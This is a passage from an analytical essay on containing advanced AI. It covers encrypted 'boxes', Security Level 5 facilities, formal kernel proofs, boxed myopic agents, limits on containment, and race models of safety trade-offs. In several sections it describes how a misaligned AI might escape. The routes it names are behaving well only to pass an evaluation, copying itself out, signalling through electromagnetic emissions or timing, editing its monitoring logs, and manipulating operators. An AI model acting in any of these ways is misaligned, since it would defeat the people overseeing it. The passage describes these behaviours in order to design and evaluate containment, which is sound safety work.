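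Dividing the numbers among three computers replaces the mathematical assumption with the physical assumption that no two of the computers leak to each other. The July 2026 post tests its method on the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that can in principle run any program. The protected version was only three times slower than the unprotected one, but all three shares were on one machine. For a real box, the post recommends putting the computers at least a kilometre apart, each in its own shielded cage, and possibly underground. A message takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre and 0.05 seconds to travel between opposite sides of the Earth. A calculation a million layers deep would therefore spend about three seconds waiting if the computers were a kilometre apart, and 14 hours if they were on opposite sides of the Earth.

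The threefold figure doesn't seem to apply to language models. Fan and colleagues name the volume of communication and constant interaction as the main overheads of multiparty systems. PUMA, one of these systems, runs inference on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model in five minutes, according to the title of its paper, which *FESC* (2026) cites. That is close to the six minutes Fan and colleagues needed with homomorphic encryption.

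### Passing the test

Encryption protects people while the AI runs. Once the team decrypts an output, it reaches people like any other, and the limits on short answers apply to it. In Christiano's scheme, safety then depends on the test.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that no such test was in sight. The proof techniques the commenter had in mind would show that an AI built by trusted people stays safe as it modifies itself, but they would not work on a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point, not the quarantine. But he thought the commenter underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. The team would then only have to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. They would still need a formal language for defining friendliness, and he conceded that finding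 one might be just as hard as the original problem.

He also pointed out that the box has other uses, such as solving problems with a single correct answer that a program can check, like factoring a large number. The team decrypts the answer only after it passes the check, so the AI has no choice about what to send. This seems the most convincing use of the scheme, though few of the things people want from a superintelligence are problems of this kind.

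The version in *FHE Can't Save Us* decrypts a whole model if it passes an evaluation. Developers in 2026 evaluate models mainly by watching what they do, so a system that behaved well only to get out would pass, and the team would release it even though the encryption had worked perfectly.

Trying again makes this worse. If a system fails, the team deletes it and learns only that it failed, since a single bit doesn't show which part of the test it failed or why. Suppose the test catches 99% of unsafe systems, and the team keeps building new ones until one passes. If all of them are unsafe, the team will release one after about a hundred attempts on average.

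### How far the cost would have to fall

The 2017 guidelines suggested that researchers might accept a slowdown of an order of magnitude. If that is the limit for medium containment, encrypted training would move from heavy to medium once its slowdown fell below a factor of ten. Starting from 40,000, the slowdown would have to shrink by a factor of more than 4,000, and by more if the weights must be encrypted too. Fan and colleagues' system was 4.5 times as fast as the earlier design they compared it with. Six successive improvements of that size would be enough, but early improvements remove the most obvious waste, and later ones may not be as large.

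The threshold is much easier to reach if the developer encrypts only the tests. If tests take up a share s of a project's computing and encryption makes them k times as expensive, the whole project costs

1 − s + sk

times as much as before. With tests at 1% of the total, a slowdown of 100 roughly doubles the bill, and one of 900 brings it to about ten times the original. At 40,000, the project would cost 401 times as much. A fall in overhead of between 45 and 400 times would therefore make encrypted testing a medium burden in money, although a long test that can't run in parallel would still take k times as long.

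Faster encryption would not make the box less restrictive. Even if encryption added no overhead, a developer who received only a pass or a fail would struggle to find out why a system had failed and fix it, so the scheme would remain heavyweight for most projects.

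## Isolated facilities and mathematically proven containers

Encryption removes the need to trust the computer that runs a dangerous AI, but it makes the computation at least thousands of times slower. A team could instead run the AI at normal speed and secure the building, the staff, the hardware and the software that controls the hardware. The most detailed specifications for such a facility come from people who want to stop foreign governments from stealing AI models.

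### Security Level 5

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for a model's weights after interviewing about thirty experts. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Level 5, the highest, should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It requires a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware components, and eight independent layers of security, compared with two at Level 3.

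In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned Level 5 into draft rules for building and running a site. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The site's network has no connection to any outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the computers that can read the protected weights. Every room with access to protected information has a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. At least two fully vetted people must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else. Nobody may bring in a wireless device.

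Shielding keeps radio signals inside, and separate power conditioning stops an eavesdropper from learning about the computation through the power line. The racks in the enclaves have their own shielding, which weakens signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, leaving one ten-billionth of their power. Staff use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards.

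An enclave runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Interactive coding is forbidden, so a researcher can't type a command into a machine that holds the weights. Outside data waits in a separate staging area while automatic filters scan for content meant to corrupt a model, and people review whatever the filters flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available filters are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

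Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This works because a leading model's weights are far larger than most useful outputs. Each organisation sets its own limit. At 10,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take 25 years to leave the enclave, while a 40,000-character program compressed to one bit per character would take four seconds.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Level 5 facilities that only run finished models and use data diodes. A data diode is a link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can travel in just one direction. If the diode let data in but not out, the AI couldn't send anything out through it, but nobody would see the AI's answers either. A useful facility therefore needs another link to carry the answers, and the AI chooses what they contain.

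### An AI is already inside

RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues also consider a misaligned model that sabotages research or escapes by copying itself. They expect defences against such a model to overlap substantially with defences against states, but their first version includes no measures specific to it. The table compares what some of the measures do against each threat.

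| Measure | Against a thief | Against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network | Blocks remote attacks | Blocks escape over the internet, unless staff add a connection |
| Radio shielding | Blocks eavesdropping | Blocks signals that the AI sends by varying its computation |
| Two-person access | One bribed employee is not enough | One persuaded employee is not enough |
| Limit on outgoing data | Prevents theft of the weights | Prevents self-copying, but not a short harmful message |
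| Signed software only | Keeps out planted code | Restricts what the AI can run in the enclave |
| Hardware inspection | Finds planted components | May find tampering |

The shielding carries over best to containing an AI. Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced model might communicate covertly by modulating its electromagnetic emissions, which an air gap alone would not block. RAND's Level 4 measures, all of which Level 5 includes, protect the monitoring logs in hardware. That would make it harder for an AI to edit the record of its actions.

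A good container also needs features that have little to do with theft, such as tripwires that the AI cannot disable and a way to return the machines to a pristine state after each test. A site could meet the draft standard without either. More importantly, staff have every reason to stop a thief from getting in or taking anything out, but an AI starts inside and they want what it produces. They may carry a dangerous design out of the building themselves because they think it is useful.

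The facility's main purpose increases this exposure. Thiergart and colleagues envision a laboratory close to automating AI research, where the protected models write and run experiments. The experiments run on confined machines outside the enclaves but within the isolated network. A researcher could therefore get far more work from an AI in such a building than from one restricted to twenty bits. The people who build and staff the site bear most of the burden.

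### Price and timetable

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that building full-scale Level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot projects that run finished models, then building full-scale facilities that the American government would own and private partners would help run. The estimate covers whole data centres, including computing capacity that a developer might have bought anyway, so it doesn't show how much the security adds to the cost.

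In 2024 RAND concluded that Level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Two years later, RAND's study of inference data centres found that proven technologies were sufficient to build a Level 5 inference data centre. That finding applies only to running trained models, and containing a system during training is still a harder problem.

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of around forty people that hoped to make Level 5 available to American laboratories within three years. By March 2026 the technical group alone had a hundred members, and the target was 2028 or 2029. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that research and development could take five years. One reason for the delay is that chip manufacturers have to build in the security features before they finalise a design.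 The task force wants laboratories to be able to activate Level 5 within six months of choosing to do so, but isn't asking them to operate at that level now.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of electromagnetic emissions outside classified sites. Staffing is a continuing expense. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. The people with the highest access need a new background check every 13 months.

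The rules would also change how a laboratory trains its models. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and any transfer too large for the outgoing limit travels on encrypted disks. Suppose two sites train a model together and normally exchange updates every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. If a courier carried the disks daily, the sites would exchange updates perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites might become infeasible.

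RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such measures are worthwhile. Some considered a limit on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Opinions on Levels 4 and 5 as a whole ranged from the view that Level 3 would be enough against any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because the experts agreed so little about human attackers, a claim that the same building would hold a superintelligence deserves even less confidence.

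### What the proof of seL4 guarantees

The building's isolation still depends on software, and testing can find only some of the errors in it. A formal proof can rule out whole classes of error. The best-known software with such a proof is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In many systems the kernel also contains a lot of other code, and one mistake there can give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means the kernel is kept very small, and device drivers and file systems run as ordinary, restricted programs.

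Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. They worked with three descriptions of it:

1. an abstract specification of what each operation may do;
2. a more detailed, executable version that fixes the data structures and algorithms;
3. the actual program, written in the language C.

The seL4 researchers proved that the C program can do nothing the executable specification forbids, and that the executable specification can do nothing the abstract specification forbids. The result covers every possible input and sequence of requests, including ones no tester would think of. If the proof's assumptions hold, an AI running on top of the kernel cannot crash it or take it over by sending it a malformed request. For particular configurations, the researchers later proved that a program cannot read or change data without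 permission, and that the compiled machine code matches the C.

This took a lot of work for a small program. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the development of tools and methods. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a similar new kernel in six person-years. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work then found another 144.

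A proof's guarantees hold only if its assumptions are true. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, some 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. The later proof about the machine code removed the need to trust the compiler, but not the hardware. Processors do not always behave as intended. RAND's 2024 report describes Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs exploit the side effects of modern processors running instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and adds that researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws. Even a correct kernel can leak data through such a flaw. The proofs about reading data also do not cover timing, so two programs might still signal to each other by making the machine faster or slower.

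The AI chips are a further problem because they run their own internal software and read memory directly. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can keep the host computer out of their memory without relying on the host's software. They report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the main processor for this, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

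At seL4's original rate of about 435 lines of C per person-year, proving a million lines correct would take 2,300 person-years. Nevo says that leading laboratories can have code bases of up to billions of lines, so nobody is going to prove all of that code. A sensible container would run the AI and most of the code as untrusted software on a small kernel. Developers would then prove the kernel and whatever passes messages to the outside. The AI would still run at close to normal speed, because most of the extra work is done before it starts.

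### Proofs written by AI

Much of the work on seL4 was writing proofs, and AI models can now do some of that work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that the programs met them. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On separate Dafny tasks that required only the proof, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These tasks are much smaller than verifying a kernel, which involves thousands of intermediate results that depend on one another. Models have improved at mathematics since then, so these rates would probably be higher in late 2026.

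People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check every step. If AI cut the labour by 90%, a proof like seL4's would take two person-years, and a proof for a million lines of code would take 230. A laboratory could easily staff the smaller project and might consider the larger one. Formal proof is one of the few strong measures that could stop being heavyweight, since every developer who uses the same kernel can rely on the same proof.

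The checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. The abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines. If an AI also wrote a specification that long, it could leave a gap that no checker would report. For example, the specification might forbid one program from writing to another's memory but not mention the processor's temperature, which the other program may be able to measure. Better AI also makes the proof's assumptions more doubtful, because a system that can prove a kernel correct may be good at finding flaws in the chip the kernel runs on.

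### A room whose door ends the episode

Even a perfect kernel cannot stop the AI from using its permitted output to manipulate people. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) try to remove the motive to do so by combining a physical box with a limited objective. They call their design a boxed myopic AI.

1. A human operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and the door closes.
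2. The agent sends messages. The operator replies and rewards it.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of exchanges, or as soon as the door opens.
4. The agent chooses its messages to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode, and gives no weight to later ones.

Suppose an episode allows 100 exchanges with a reward of up to 1 each. After 40 of them, the agent considers persuading the operator to seize control of a power station. The operator would have to open the door to leave, which would end the episode, and the agent would lose up to 60 points of further reward. Nothing the operator did outside could earn the agent any reward, because the episode would already be over. This agent therefore has no reason to seek power over the outside world, although most goals would give an agent some reason to do so.

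The low-bandwidth oracle also optimizes only for its next reward, but its safety depends on keeping answers short. Cohen and colleagues allow a long exchange and rely on the room for safety. An operator could spend hours discussing a proof or a design with the AI and take the result away afterwards.

A weak point in the argument is what the agent believes about its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions lead to rewards, and more than one explanation may fit that experience. The reward could be whatever the operator types in the room, or whatever is eventually written about the episode in a record outside the room. An agent that believed the second explanation would have a reason to get somebody to alter the record after the door opened.

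Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour explanations that need less memory. Assuming that keeping track of the outside world takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone, they prove that the agent will, with high probability, eventually stop relying on explanations that give it a reason to influence the outside world. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, but does so less often as the agent learns. In the long run, the agent earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

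The guarantee only holds eventually, so the agent may have the wrong beliefs during its early episodes, and one bad episode could be enough to cause serious harm. The proof also assumes that the explanations the agent considers include a correct one, that the room does not leak, and that the agent maximises the reward its designers specified. Running the full algorithm would take far too much computation to be practical. A developer could use the same room and episodes with an ordinary model, but the theorem would no longer apply.

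Even an agent with no interest in the outside world can harm it by accident. The surest way to earn 100 points may be to flatter or frighten the operator, who then leaves the room with a false belief. The agent gains nothing from any harm that follows, but it has no reason to prevent it. The arrangement also rules out any task that needs live access to the outside, such as running a website or repairing a customer's software.

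Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, replaces the human operator with superintelligences that check one another. Several very different systems sit in separate boxes and communicate only through a shared record, where they submit changes to themselves and proofs that they are aligned. They judge one another's submissions without seeing the other judgements. The protocol finds the largest group of systems that usually agree and treats its majority view as the truth. A system leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof. The protocol is meant to expose dishonest systems because they cannot communicate directly and so will contradict one another. However, the mathematics assumes that a dishonest system agrees with any other only half the time, and two dishonest systems that approve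 everything would agree every time. Negozio concedes that the protocol needs substantial computing power, and does not say how to build the boxes. Using several boxes also raises the total risk of an escape. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be almost 10%.

### Can anybody guarantee containment?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that containment cannot be guaranteed. They prove that no procedure can take any program R and any input D and always report, correctly and in finite time, whether running R on D will harm people. Such a procedure, which they call Harm(R, D), could also be used to determine whether any program will eventually stop on a given input, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this in every case.

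1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Harm can therefore determine whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, this contradicts Turing's result, so Harm cannot exist.

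For example, T might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To classify the combined program, Harm would have to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. People can still be certain about particular ones. For example, a program that only prints the number 7 and stops is harmless if its output controls nothing dangerous. The paper's own example of busy beavers also supports this. These are the programs of a given size, for a very simple imaginary computer, that write the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 the record for programs with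 five internal states was 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty programs had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that determined whether each of 181,385,789 programs stops.

A safety check can also be designed so that its only mistakes are rejections of harmless programs. For example, it might reject every program that contains a harmful instruction, whether or not the program would ever reach it. That check would reject the Goldbach program without any analysis of prime numbers. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Switching a machine off permanently would fail their test, even though it would contain the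 machine.

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about the container. Klein and colleagues chose a small kernel and wrote it so that they could verify it. Their result holds whatever runs on top of the kernel, so nobody has to predict what that will be. Similarly, engineers designing a shielded room need to know how much the walls weaken a signal, but not what it contains.

Real computers also have finite memory, so Turing's result does not strictly apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. This does not help in practice, because 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The obstacles to predicting a large AI are the amount of computation required and the lack of a formal definition of harm.

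Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They are right that people can't verify an answer to such a problem the way they can verify a train schedule. A check that never approved a harmful plan for stopping an epidemic would probably have to reject almost every plan, including the ones that would work.

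## Why a competing team would skip a costly safety measure

The 2017 guidelines claim that heavy containment would make a team fall behind, and they cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) in support. The paper models an AI race to calculate how much safety a team will give up to build the first powerful AI.

### The fastest team wins

The model has four rules.

1. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
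2. Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the race ends.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The number e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's success.

At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a team gives up one unit of capability to be completely safe.

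Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

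The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of 1 or Δ/e, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same result.

With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 at e = 1, which gives a 70% chance of disaster, and 0.6 at e = 0.5, which gives a 40% chance. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8 at e = 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, more than the 0.4 it would get from the leader's success, so it would overtake the leader.

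Since s also measures how far safety precautions set a team back, the formula gives the largest setback the leader will accept. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would accept a container that sets it back by 0.5 if e = 0.5, but not if e = 1. Either team would choose total safety if it had no rival. The leader skips the container because it expects that using it would let the follower win with even less safety.

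### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also let each team's capability vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and calculated the average chance of disaster. A high μ means differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
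|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. But they can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. In this case, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

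Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make a team less careful. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only make a disaster more likely. A leader that sees a rival just behind it knows that it can take few precautions without losing its lead. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

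Nobody has measured μ or e for a real AI developer, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what could reduce the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams and reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects. There were many teams even before the recent boom. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

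### How long a lead lasts

The race model does not include time, but a simple calculation shows how quickly a container uses up a lead. Suppose a developer is L months ahead and its container reduces its speed by a fraction d. A rival working at full speed gains d months of progress every month, so it catches up after L/d months. The table assumes a four-month lead.

| Effect of the container | d | Months until the rival catches up | Work the leader completes by then |
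|---|---|---|---|
| 25% slower | 0.25 | 16 | 12 months |
| Half speed | 0.5 | 8 | 4 months |
| 3-fold slowdown | 0.667 | 6 | 2 months |
| 10-fold slowdown | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2 weeks |
| 1,000-fold slowdown | 0.999 | 4.0 | 3 hours |
| 40,000-fold slowdown | 0.999975 | 4.0 | 4 minutes |

The third column never falls below four months, because even a developer that stops work completely stays ahead for that long. But a larger slowdown sharply reduces the work a developer completes before it loses its lead. A developer that trained its models under today's encryption would lose its lead about as fast as one that paused, and would complete almost no work in that time. Even a threefold slowdown would use up the lead in half a year.

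Temporary use shortens the lead much less. A container in use for t months reduces the lead by d × t months, which can never be more than t. If the leader stopped everything else for one month of testing in the heaviest container available, it would still be three months ahead. A short test in a heavy container is therefore much easier to accept than permanent confinement, provided the developer can safely return to lighter containment afterwards.

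The calculation assumes that the rival keeps a constant speed and learns nothing from the leader. The rival will catch up sooner if it can copy the leader's published methods, or if the leader relies on its own AI for research, since confining that AI also slows the leader's researchers.

### Luck and the loser's safety

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race. Their teams are states competing for a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

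exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and almost always at m = 100. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and lead/enmity, so the earlier formula describes a race without luck.

Less decisive races are usually safer because cutting corners does less to improve a team's odds of winning. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive language models seem to fit that description better than a search for an unknown principle does. If so, using a heavy container would hurt a team's odds more than it would in a less decisive race.

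Luck also changes the effect of information. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In one of the paper's examples, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at m = 6. The paper illustrates each situation with one Cold War example, which is not enough to test the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, thinking it was far behind, rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

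In the original race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter too, perhaps because both sides run dangerous tests. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses 55% of the safety level it would have chosen in the original race, as long as that level was below the maximum. Each side has less reason to take precautions because a careless rival can still cause the disaster.

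A larger lead may not help if the rivals are bitter enough. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when enmity is moderate, a laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors' account of the same work, a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. So a leader that uses its lead to build a good container might still face a desperate competitor without one.

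### When rules help and when they don't

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that race in pairs and imitate whichever strategy earns more. An unsafe team works s times as fast as a safe one (s now stands for speed), but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has won. When the final prize is near and much larger than any income along the way, two thresholds determine the outcome.

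Two unsafe teams reach the prize s times sooner than two safe ones and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore do better to be safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour spreads by itself only if it also pays in a mixed population. A safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, safety pays better when ½ is greater than 1½ × s(1 − p), or

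p > 1 − 1/(3s).

| Speed advantage of unsafe teams | Safety is better for both above this risk | Safety spreads by itself above this risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 78% |
| 3 times | 67% | 89% |
| 10 times | 90% | 97% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 99.97% |

Between the two risk thresholds, teams choose unsafe development even though all of them would earn more by being safe, so regulation helps. Above the higher threshold, teams choose safety without regulation. Below the lower one, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm because it delays the benefits. When the prize is very distant, steady income matters more, and safe teams can come to dominate at risks that would not deter anyone from unsafe development in a short race.

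The last row seems to imply that a container with a 1,000-fold slowdown is worthwhile only if disaster is almost certain. This is because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race. In the basic model, the most a team can lose is its own winnings. They report that the results hold when the other racers share the loss, but people outside the race still don't count. If a disaster could kill those people, careful development would be worthwhile at a far lower risk.

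### Restraint as a response to restraint

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop development permanently. Each firm continues regardless of what the other does when the risk is low compared with the profits from further development, but when the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops too.

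If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Greater openness therefore helps here, whereas it usually increased the danger in the 2013 model. The two results concern different kinds of information. A team that knows its rival's capability can work out how much safety it must give up to win. If it can see what its rival is doing, it can hold back when the rival does. A developer deciding whether to use a heavy container would mostly want to know whether its rival is really using one.

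Even this kind of openness can backfire. Each firm in the model may suspect that the other will never stop. If they trust each other little, both race until disaster. If they trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh quote two company leaders whose remarks fit the high-risk case. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

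Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that favour cooperation:

- high trust, or confidence that the others will cooperate;
- shared upside, or large gains if everyone is careful;
- shared downside, or large losses if everyone is careless;
- low exposure, or a small loss for anyone who is careful alone;
- low advantage, or a small gain for anyone who is careless alone.

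Heavy containment does badly on exposure, because a developer that adopts it alone loses nearly all its speed, and on advantage, because a developer that skips it while others comply faces almost no competition. Lighter containers improve both, which is a reason to make containment less burdensome even if nobody can make it mandatory. Askell and her co-authors also think developers may believe their interests conflict more than they do, in which case better information could help without any change in the technology.

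Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar objection to the view that racing is always the best choice. They argue that supporters of this view may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Supporters treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if a team's restraint can slow its rival down, comparing racing with restraint while holding the rival's behaviour fixed gives the wrong answer.

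People in a laboratory also respond to their opponents. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but built up a risk that could reach a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so willingness to take risks was not the whole explanation. The stakes were small and the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive pressure than about how a company would treat a danger to everyone.

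### Is there only one winner?

A race for a single prize is the worst case for a slow, careful team. But real AI companies can sell competing products at the same time, and one that comes second still has customers. Their enmity, as the 2013 model defines it, may therefore be well below 1, which would let them take more safety precautions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single prize with profits that two firms earn continuously. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm exceeds the level of capability that this research can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Either firm can pause development at any time and resume later.

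Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. When the risk is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Firms find pacing easier to sustain when safety research is faster or when they care more about future profits. Pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, since a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices.

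If several firms can win, the case that a careful firm must lose is therefore weaker, but firms still have an incentive to race. The market also may not stay that way. If one system could improve itself quickly enough to leave all the others behind, companies would again be racing to be the only winner, at the time when they most needed a strong container.

### Does safety always cost speed?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states as fact that developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier. This is clearly true when the safety measure is a container that multiplies the computation by thousands, but it is less obvious for safety measures in general. A reader's comment on *ai arms race*, a LessWrong page about the 2013 model, suggests that AI systems may need some safety to be effective at all. For example, few people would buy a coding assistant that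 regularly deleted their files.

Some parts of a container may save time. The 2016 survey lists trustworthy logs and exact reproducibility among its requirements, and both help programmers find ordinary bugs. A container also saves time if it prevents an accident that would have interrupted the work. Suppose a year-long project has a 20% chance of an escape that would halt it for four months, which is an expected delay of 0.8 months. A container that prevented the escape but slowed the work by 5% would add about 0.6 months, so a team that cared only about speed should use it. With a tenfold slowdown, the same project would take ten years, and no plausible delay from an accident would justify that.

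Heavy schemes therefore do involve a trade-off, but the lightest ones may not. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) recommend developing cheap, ready-made confinement software because more teams will use a defence that is easy to install. They also worry that a team that installed it might feel it had done its duty. Stafford and his co-authors similarly warn that competitors may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, losing part of the benefit.

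### Who pays for a disaster

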